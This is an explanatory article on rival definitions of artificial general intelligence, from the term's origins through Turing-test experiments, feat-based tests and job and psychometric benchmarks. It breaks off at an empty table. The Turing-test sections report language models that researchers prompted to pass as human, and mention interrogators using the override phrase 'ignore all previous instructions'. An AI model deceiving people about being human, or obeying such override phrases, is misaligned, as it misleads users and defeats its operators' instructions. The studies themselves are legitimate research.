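# What counts as AGI: definitions by task performance, by learning speed and by generality

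## Where did the term AGI come from, and what are people disagreeing about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine whose intelligence has something like the range of a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess or transcribes speech. Several large AI companies have made building one their stated goal, but there is no generally accepted definition. Some people define AGI by the work a system can do, some by how quickly it learns something new, and some by the ordinary meaning of the word "general". A system can therefore count as AGI under one definition but not another.

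When OpenAI released its AI model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Many researchers disagreed with them, largely over what the term means. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that machines had reached AGI several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others they still lacked essential faculties. The term has steered trillions of dollars of investment, according to Musser, and some government policies now refer to it. The computer scientist Pei Wang said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that no regulation could fit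 all the definitions at once.

### A new name for an old ambition

The people who founded AI research in the 1950s wanted to build thinking machines. Their most ambitious projects failed, and in the 1970s and 1980s most of the field turned to specific problems and special-purpose solutions (Wang, 2007, *Artificial General Intelligence*). The original goal fell into disrepute. Ben Goertzel, who did most to spread the term AGI, told Musser that "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about real thinking machines in the 1990s.

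The earliest known use of the phrase comes from outside that circle, in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and is usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such a system had to be able to replace people at jobs such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle, but it did not have to be conscious or built like a brain.

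Goertzel and his friends arrived at the same three words without knowing of this paper. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on attempts to build broadly capable AI, under the working title "Real AI". That title was too provocative because it wrongly implied that systems such as chess programs were not real AI. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for something better, and that Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the phrase lacked the pizazz of "artificial life", but that nobody had offered anything better. The entrepreneur Peter Voss gave a slightly different account, telling an interviewer for Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg had chosen the title together.

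The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but Goertzel had two objections to that term. It implied that existing systems, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, were weak, which seemed needlessly insulting to their builders. And the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. The name "AGI" also recalled the "g factor" of psychology, the common factor that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Wang, who contributed to the early discussions, at first thought the "G" redundant because, as he told Emerj, AI "should be general by definition". He changed his mind when he saw that most of his colleagues no longer used "AI" that way.

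The book, edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, came out in November 2006. That year, about 40 researchers met for a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he discovered there how many of his peers had been keeping such interests quiet to protect their reputations. Annual conferences followed from 2008. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term AGI was pejorative because it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on narrow problems, although some of that narrow work later helped to advance machine intelligence.

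The founders mostly shared an objection to specialization. Wang reports that participants in the book and the workshop agreed that researchers should study intelligence as a whole, but had no consensus on what AGI was or how to achieve it. This partly explains the later disagreement, because "not narrow" was enough to distinguish their work from chess programs in 2006 but doesn't specify how general or how capable a system must be to count as AGI.

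### Breadth and level

The term AGI conflates breadth, meaning how many kinds of problem a system can handle, with level, meaning how well it handles them. Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do almost nothing else, whereas the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but would attempt almost any task.

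Many definitions implicitly require both generality and a certain level of performance. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several definitions, including one from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, who wants an intelligence that is flexible and general, and about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems separately on performance and generality, so AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could rank near the top for performance while remaining narrow.

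Their scale for breadth had only two settings, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, preferred a scale with five degrees, and the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records their objection that generality is not a yes-or-no property. The objection seems right, since a range of tasks can be wider or narrower by degrees. If so, somebody has to decide where AGI begins on both scales.

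Superintelligence means ability far above the human level. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would greatly outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work, in a passage that jefftk (2026) quotes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The AGI pioneers expected machines to pass through the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", and keep improving. Usage has since drifted, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now use the term AGI mean what he would call superintelligence, or else are wondering whether the machine is conscious. The Decoder reports that Legg distinguishes three stages: a "minimal AGI" that does the cognitive tasks most people can do, a "full AGI" that also covers exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories, and superintelligence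 beyond that. Two people can agree about what a machine does and still disagree about whether it is AGI if one compares it with a typical adult and the other with Einstein.

### Three ways to read the term

The main definitions of AGI are based on task performance, learning speed or generality. These correspond to three ways an employer might choose among applicants, by the certificates they hold, by how fast they pick up the work in a trial week, or by how many different posts they could fill. With people, the choice of method often matters little. Someone who has qualified as an electrician had to learn the trade in a human lifetime, with a human brain, and can probably learn to hang a door. A machine that passes the same tests may have been built or trained in an entirely different way, so it isn't safe to infer that it learns quickly or can do other jobs.

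Task-based definitions count a system as AGI when it performs a stated task, or collection of tasks, at a stated human level. The best-known example is OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early researchers, had earlier proposed an "employment test", which programs would pass if they could in principle take over economically important jobs. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopted this test as a working definition. Task-based definitions are practical because people affected by AI care what it can do, and outsiders can check performance without a theory of how minds work. But somebody has to choose the tasks, and a system may perform the chosen ones using methods that fail on similar ones. Legg therefore leaves the list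 open. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he proposed calling a machine AGI once people who make some effort to find a cognitive task on which it falls below human performance can no longer find one.

A learning-speed definition of AGI is based on how much experience a system needs to acquire a new skill, so past accomplishments prove little. The researcher François Chollet proposed the best-known version in 2019. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes his argument, test scores measure skill, and a developer can increase a system's skill with enough training data without the system gaining any general ability to reason. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, similarly told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet and would learn better than people do from far less reading. Human development shows that someone can learn quickly but still lack many abilities.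 Young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning, the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. A four-year-old would therefore do very well on a learning-speed definition despite failing almost any task-based definition of general intelligence.

The generality definition is closest to the sense in which the founders used the word. It defines AGI as a single system that can handle an open-ended range of problems, even if its performance is mediocre. In 2007 Wang and Goertzel said they meant a machine with the potential to solve a problem in any domain, given suitable experience, not one able to solve every problem. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig went further in 2023, arguing that language models had already reached AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Covering many tasks is not enough under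 this definition. MIRI gives the example of a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs of the day, which might be superhuman at some tasks but would not necessarily carry what it had learned from one domain to another or cope with a problem outside its collection. The standing objection is that nothing is fully general. Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in people or machines, and even Goertzel concedes that every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others. He replies that some systems can still be more general than others, which seems correct, but people would again have to choose a cut-off.

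The three kinds of definition overlap somewhat. The framework from Morris's team focuses on performance, but it includes learning new skills among the tasks a general system should manage. Gubrud's definition had elements of all three.

### How a model learns and how people test it

Most of the evidence in these disputes comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers give to many systems to compare the results. Some benchmarks are exams written for people, and a machine's scores on these can be misleading. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that such exams cannot show whether a system is repeating its training data or has flexible ability, and that a machine with a good score may not be able to do what a person with the same score could.

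Her worry is easier to understand if you know roughly how the systems learn. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs vast quantities of text and other data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Developers then usually freeze the weights and release the model. The model can still learn during use from instructions, worked examples or the results of its own earlier attempts, as long as these are in its current input. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so what the model learned is lost once the input is gone, unless other software has kept a record.

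That other software is the harness, the program around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. It can greatly affect performance. The AGI Society reports that on one benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone who claims that a system is or isn't AGI therefore has to say whether the system includes the harness.

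Learning speed is also hard to compare because learners have different priors, meaning what they know before they start the task. Babies are born with some expectations about the world, and an adult trying a new video game has decades of experience handling objects and probably a few hundred hours of playing other games. A model has its training data, which may include descriptions of thousands of similar games. If the adult wins after ten minutes and the model after twenty, the result means little until someone decides how to account for this prior knowledge.

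Finally, "human level" requires a reference human, and definitions differ widely on which one to use. For minimal AGI, Legg uses what most people can do. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in a 2025 definition, use a well-educated adult. Morris and her colleagues use percentiles of skilled adults. OpenAI's charter refers only to "humans", which is an odd standard for most economically valuable work because no individual is a competent surgeon, tax lawyer, welder and simultaneous interpreter. In 2013, MIRI doubted that any single human could pass its own favored test of general intelligence, which consisted of the vocational exams for a long list of important jobs.

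## Can a single feat, such as passing the Turing test or writing a bestseller, show general intelligence?

The simplest task-based definitions of AGI name a single feat, such as passing for a person in conversation, writing a bestseller or earning a university degree. These tests are easy to understand, but they assume that no narrower machine could perform the same feat, and nobody can check that in advance.

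### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing devised the oldest of these tests to avoid having to define thinking. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a parlor game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, the judge just has to tell a machine from a person.

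Typing hides the players' voices and bodies, so the game compares only their minds. Turing also liked the format because an interrogator can raise almost any subject. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, an addition and a chess problem. The imaginary respondent declines to write the sonnet and, after a 30-second pause, gets the addition wrong by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but it suits the game, since consistently perfect arithmetic would expose a machine. He admitted that a machine might fail because it thought very differently from a person. He therefore meant success to count in a machine's favor, without failure counting much against it.

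Turing predicted that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He offered this only as a forecast, but people often treat it as the pass mark.

### Longer and stricter versions

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, called Turing "very specifically nonspecific" about details such as how long the questioning should last and how sophisticated the judges should be. Others have specified these details in different ways. The inventor Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that could pass, and MIRI expected that the winner would have to fool half the judges for 30 minutes while interpreting sound and pictures. No program had won that prize when the contest petered out at the end of the 2010s.

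Kurzweil wrote the rules for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who doubted that any machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Three judges each spend two hours chatting with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. All the candidates may invent life stories. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

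*When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, describes a still more demanding version. "Long" means the test lasts at least two hours. "Informed" means the judges and the confederates (the people who compete with the machine to seem human) are experts on current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means both groups do their best to expose the machine. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the confederates.

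That last condition is fairly lenient. If there are five confederates, half the judges have to rank the machine above at least one of them, so a machine could be noticeably less convincing than most people, come second to last and still pass. Judges who ranked the six candidates at random would place the machine above at least one person five times in six. This version is hard because of the judges' expertise and the time they have. Metaculus still listed the question as open in October 2025, and there seems to have been no report of such a test since.

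### Machines pass the short version

Turing's forecast came true, or very nearly did, about 25 years late. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model and then guessed which it was. When the partner was a model, they guessed correctly only 60% of the time. However, they had less time than Turing allowed and could not question a person alongside the model for comparison.

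In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays participants to take part in research. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to decide which was the human. Participants took turns as the interrogator and as the person being questioned. In a later experiment, 205 people from Prolific took the test for a full 15 minutes.

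Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some recent news and information about the game. They also gave some models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators could catch a weak imposter. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%.

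| System | Persona | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | not tested |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games. Participants did no better if they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often. But Jones and Bergen did not seek out AI experts, so their results do not show how a machine would do on the Metaculus version.

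One objection is that the researchers, rather than the models, worked out how to seem human. Bergen partly accepts this, saying in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried to remove the researchers' contribution by giving ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human players received and having it write its own role instructions. They also ran the test in Finnish. They predicted that the judges would identify the model because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English in training, and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language.

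The prediction was wrong. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. Although the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes rather than five, the median judge asked only five questions because the judges were also answering someone else's. The sample is also too small to rule out that Finnish judges would be right about two times in three.

Machines have done less well at imitating speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) extended the Turing test to tasks such as captioning images and estimating colors, with 37 AI systems and more than 1,900 human judges. The phrase "narrowing gap" in the title suggests that some difference remains. In September 2026, the AGI Society had no direct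 Turing test of GPT-6 Astra to report and relied on the results of earlier GPT models.

### What the judges are judging

Scores in Jones and Bergen's Turing test are a poor guide to how capable the machines are. GPT-4o can write programs and explain tax law, while ELIZA mostly turns people's sentences back into questions, yet GPT-4o scored no higher than ELIZA when it wasn't told to adopt a persona. Telling GPT-4.5 to adopt one doubled its score without changing the model.

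The conversations help explain this. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their choices were most often the witness's writing style or how the conversation flowed. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Not knowing something was among the better clues that a witness was human, so a model had to leave much of its knowledge out of its answers. In Finland, the judges who relied on colloquial language were wrong more often than right, because ChatGPT's slang was convincing and some of the humans wrote carefully.

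Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a person. That idea may change as people get used to chatbots, so the same machine might pass one year and fail the next. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* is harsher, calling the test a measure of the observer's gullibility. But Jones and Bergen's interrogators caught ELIZA about four times out of five, so they didn't accept just any chatbot as human. Every game also set a machine against a real person, so the machine had to be more than vaguely plausible.

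This reply doesn't show that seeming human is the same as being intelligent. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, people sometimes behave unintelligently, and some intelligent behavior, such as doing long sums quickly without a mistake, is not humanlike. People can also fail imitation games. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier study in which second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, struggled to pass as members of the Finnish majority. We can't infer anything about their general intelligence from their failure to imitate a particular group.

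*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* accepts that machines have passed the Turing test as first conceived, but treats this as one piece of evidence among many. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) argues that the traditional test can't reliably detect AGI and proposes a replacement. That criticism seems right, because the results show that a machine can hold a short conversation as a person would, but leave most of its other abilities untested. Holding such a conversation had seemed impossibly hard for decades.

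### A bestselling book

Writing a bestseller looks like a better test of depth. One version of the criterion requires a book of at least 200 pages, written from a prompt of at most one paragraph, to reach the *New York Times* bestseller list. A novelist has to keep a plot consistent over hundreds of pages and know what readers will find funny, frightening or hard to believe. This may seem to require a broad understanding of human life.

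In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median forecast for when machines would write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list was around 2049, more than ten years before the date by which respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task. The respondents evidently didn't think that writing a bestseller would require the full range of human abilities.

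Blind comparisons show that machine prose can appeal to expert readers, at least in short passages. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and chatbots to imitate award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the chatbots worked from a prompt alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. After the researchers further trained a model on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine's versions. The bestseller criterion resembles the prompt-only condition because it allows only a short prompt. Passages of 450 words are also too short to show whether a machine can sustain a plot.

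Even a machine that wrote very good novels might not sell many, because sales also depend on the author's fame and on luck. In 2013 *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by the unknown Robert Galbraith, sold about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain in its first few months. When a newspaper revealed that Galbraith was J. K. Rowling, the same book went to the top of the bestseller lists. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) split more than 14,000 people into separate online music markets that offered the same 48 unknown songs. When people could see what others in their market had downloaded, different songs became hits in different markets. The best songs rarely flopped and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the rest was hard to predict.

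Advertising a book as AI-written would give it an extra advantage, because people might buy it out of curiosity. If the publisher kept quiet, the public might never learn that a machine had passed the test. It is also hard to establish how much a person contributed. Rie Qudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024 for the novel *Tokyo Sympathy Tower*, said that about 5% of the text came word for word from ChatGPT. Her novel is clearly human work, but in other cases a person could choose the best of 50 machine drafts, cut the dull chapters and fix the ending. The rule about a one-paragraph prompt is meant to exclude such help, but nobody can tell from sales figures whether it was followed.

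### A peer-reviewed paper

Publishing a scientific paper seems to require several abilities that a conversation doesn't. A researcher has to find a question worth asking, design a study, interpret the results and persuade experts who are looking for mistakes. In peer review, other scientists decide whether a journal or conference should accept the work, whereas a bestseller depends on the public's taste.

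But if this test is taken literally, a program with no intelligence passed it years ago. In 2005 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, which generates fake computer science papers by filling templates with random jargon. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 nonsense papers from conference proceedings. SCIgen had produced many of them, and some of the conferences had supposedly reviewed their submissions.

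More serious attempts began with language models. The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers itself. In 2025 the company submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organizers' consent. One received scores high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. Workshops are much less selective than the main conference, and Sakana judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. Later that year another company, Intology, said that its system Zochi had written a paper, with some human help on figures and formatting, that was accepted for the main program of ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

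Even at top conferences, acceptance is a noisy signal of a paper's quality. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same sample of submissions. They estimated that about half the list of accepted papers would change if they repeated the process. A machine can also submit far more papers than a person. If ten mediocre papers each have a 20% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

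Asking people who know the problem well to judge the result is a more informative test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, but the outcome suggests that the agents could carry out research without being able to judge what makes it credible.

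Mathematics offers an even stricter check, since a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI presented a proof by an internal model in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to put the proof into a form that a computer could check, and to verify it. Hardly any mathematician will ever do anything comparable, so this feat goes far beyond getting a paper accepted.

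Even so, these feats don't fall on a single scale, and a machine that can do the hardest can't be assumed to do the rest. A famous open problem has a precise question and a clear standard of success, whereas the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what to try and what their results meant. The AGI Society also warns against counting feats by different models together. The model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so the proof is little evidence of whether Astra is AGI.

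### Making coffee and earning a degree

Some proposed feats are much more ordinary. The coffee test, which Goertzel and colleagues suggested in 2012, asks a robot to enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee. It has to find the machine and the coffee, then discover what the buttons do. The idea came from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build such a robot. The test is appealing because no two kitchens are alike, so a fixed routine should fail.

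In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated the two halves of the coffee test separately. One of its robots tidied kitchens in homes that were not in its training data, and another made espresso for many hours on a machine it had practiced with. A robot that combined the two would have shown only that it could work in kitchens. Few mathematicians could write a proof like the one for Navier–Stokes, but the machine that produced it did not first have to be taught to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which most teenagers could do.

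Goertzel's robot student test is more ambitious. He would call a robot an AGI once it could enroll at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree. Exam results alone would not meet this criterion. Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted answers by GPT-4 to psychology exams at the University of Reading. The markers failed to notice 94% of them and on average gave them higher grades than the real students. However, GPT-4 hadn't attended any lectures and had presumably learned a great deal of psychology during its training. Goertzel's test requires the robot to learn as students do, so it partly tests how the robot acquires knowledge, which brings it close to a learning-speed definition.

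### Why chess misled people

All these tests depend on the same argument. Everyone known to have done the feat has general intelligence, so a machine that does it must have it too. Chess is the best-known counterexample to this argument.

In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have captured what was central to human thought. They allowed that some simple trick might produce excellent chess without explaining anything about the mind, but saw no sign of one. MIRI notes that the mathematician I. J. Good, who had imagined an ultraintelligent machine, still said in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring such a machine very close. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it couldn't hold a conversation or recognize a chess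 piece in a photograph.

Computers could play strong chess without most of the abilities that people use, because they could search through far more moves than any person. Early researchers had seen only people play chess well, and people become grandmasters by using memory, planning and pattern recognition that also serve them elsewhere. It was natural to suppose that a machine would need the same abilities.

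Probability makes the error clearer. When a machine performs a feat, the odds that it is generally intelligent should rise by a factor of

P(feat | general intelligence) ÷ P(feat | no general intelligence).

If a machine without general intelligence had only a 1% chance of playing grandmaster chess, and a machine with it was almost certain to, success would multiply the odds that a machine had general intelligence by about 100. Once engineers had found a way to play at that level by search, a narrow machine was almost certain to succeed too. The multiplier fell to about one, so a win at chess was almost no evidence of general intelligence. Newell and Good had underestimated a narrow machine's chance of success because they couldn't think of the shortcut.

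Engineers may be able to achieve any single feat through a shortcut that doesn't require general intelligence, and announcing a prize for the feat makes this more likely because they can then look for one. MIRI gives the example of self-driving cars. A researcher in the 1960s might well have taken one as a sign of AGI, since it has to act quickly in a complicated and uncertain world, but Google made the problem easier by mapping the roads in great detail beforehand.

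OpenAI didn't build GPT-4.5 to win the imitation game, and a set of written instructions was enough to prepare it, whereas IBM's engineers worked for years on Deep Blue, a machine built for chess. When a system does well at something its developers weren't aiming for, a purpose-built shortcut is a less likely explanation. But this evidence comes from knowing how the system was made and what else it can do, which the score doesn't show.

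### Is language different?

Defenders of the Turing test can fairly reply that it covers far more than chess does. A chess program faces only chess positions, but in a conversation the judge can ask about chess, then poetry, then how to comfort a grieving friend. The judge can pose any problem that people can put into words. A machine that could answer every such question as well as a person would have every human ability that shows up in typed answers, and it would be unreasonable to call it narrow. Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require solving all the other central problems of AI, and Roman Yampolskiy has proposed the Turing test as the defining example.

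The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even perfect conversation would not prove intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length and looks up what to say next. It would pass the Turing test without thinking. The argument seems logically sound, but nobody could build the machine. Even a conversation of eight messages of 300 characters each, using only 26 letters and a space, could take about 10³⁴³⁵ forms, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine has to produce its replies from something vastly smaller than Block's table, so it must handle conversations it has never stored.

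The defenders' argument concerns every question a judge could ask, but in practice a judge asks very few. Suppose a machine answers badly on a fraction *f* of topics. If a judge asks *k* questions at random, the chance that none of them falls on a weak topic is (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The median conversation in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games had eight messages, about four of them from the interrogator. A machine that has trouble with one topic in ten would avoid its weak topics in four random questions about 66% of the time. With 100 questions, the chance would fall to about 0.003%. Real interrogators don't choose questions at random, and most of those in the experiment kept to small talk, where language models are strong.

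This is the strongest argument for long interviews by expert judges, who would know where to look for weaknesses. But their expertise could also make the result harder to interpret. The most accurate interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study typed nonsense or used tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. An expert might identify a machine through such tricks, or because it knew more about medieval Hungary than a person would, without finding anything that a person could do and the machine could not. To test intelligence, the judges would have to assess how well each candidate did as many kinds of work as they could think of, instead of trying to tell which one was human. They would then need to agree on which kinds of work to include and how well a person should be expected to do them.

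## How do definitions built on many tasks set the human level?

A shortcut that works for one task usually won't work for the next, so a narrow machine is less likely to meet a definition that covers many tasks. The main proposals take their tasks from the labor market or from psychologists' theories of intelligence, and some set a standard that most adults would fail.

### Jobs as the test

Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. The example jobs on his lecture slides include financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a machine that could do only office work would presumably fail. Programs only need to be able to automate the jobs, he explained, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. MIRI's version uses a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a US commercial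 driver's license.

OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard than Nilsson's, because it requires systems to "outperform" people at most economically valuable work. It doesn't define how to count "most". Ten of the 800 or so occupations in US labor statistics employ roughly a fifth of all workers. A machine that could do only those ten jobs would cover about 20% of work counted by workers, little more than 1% counted by occupations, and a different share counted by wages.

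OpenAI tried to measure such work with *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark with at least 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Each task is based on something an expert produced at work. Other experts compare a model's version with a person's, without knowing which is which, and rate the model's as better, as good or worse, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals in 2025. OpenAI later reported that its GPT-5.2 beat or tied them on 70.9% of tasks, according to VentureBeat.

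The human level on GDPval is somewhere above 50%, rather than at 100%, because two equally good professionals would each beat or tie the other at least half the time, and more often if the graders called many ties. The tasks are also well specified, so somebody has already worked out what needs doing and written it down, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two were the top models on its index of general capabilities. One research group doesn't represent the whole economy, but its staff know what work they would accept from a colleague.

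When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said the model probably marked the onset of AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported this claim alongside the charter's definition. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for Astra. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, relied on other measures. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra uses software better and faster than its predecessor, but it does little to show whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

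### DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI*, a framework that Morris and her colleagues published in 2023, grades performance and generality separately and arranges the grades in a grid. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. The table shows the five levels above "No AI", with examples the team gave at the time.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
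|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that Competent is the level closest to most earlier ideas of AGI. A system reaches this level by matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, so it may be poor at some and superhuman at others.

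The "skilled adult" standard is more demanding than it seems because Morris's team compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. They would judge its written English against that of fluent adults and, by the same logic, its translations from Japanese against those of people who know Japanese, and its legal advice against that of lawyers. The comparison group changes with the task, and no single person belongs to all the groups.

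The grid also came without a set of tests, so no official score can confirm or refute a claim that a 2026 model has reached the Competent level.

### A battery borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it does specify what to test. Its tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which most major IQ tests now use in some form. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who remember long strings of digits also tend to remember lists of words, the two tests probably draw on a common ability.

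One widely used version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and turned the rest into ten areas. Each area is worth ten points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
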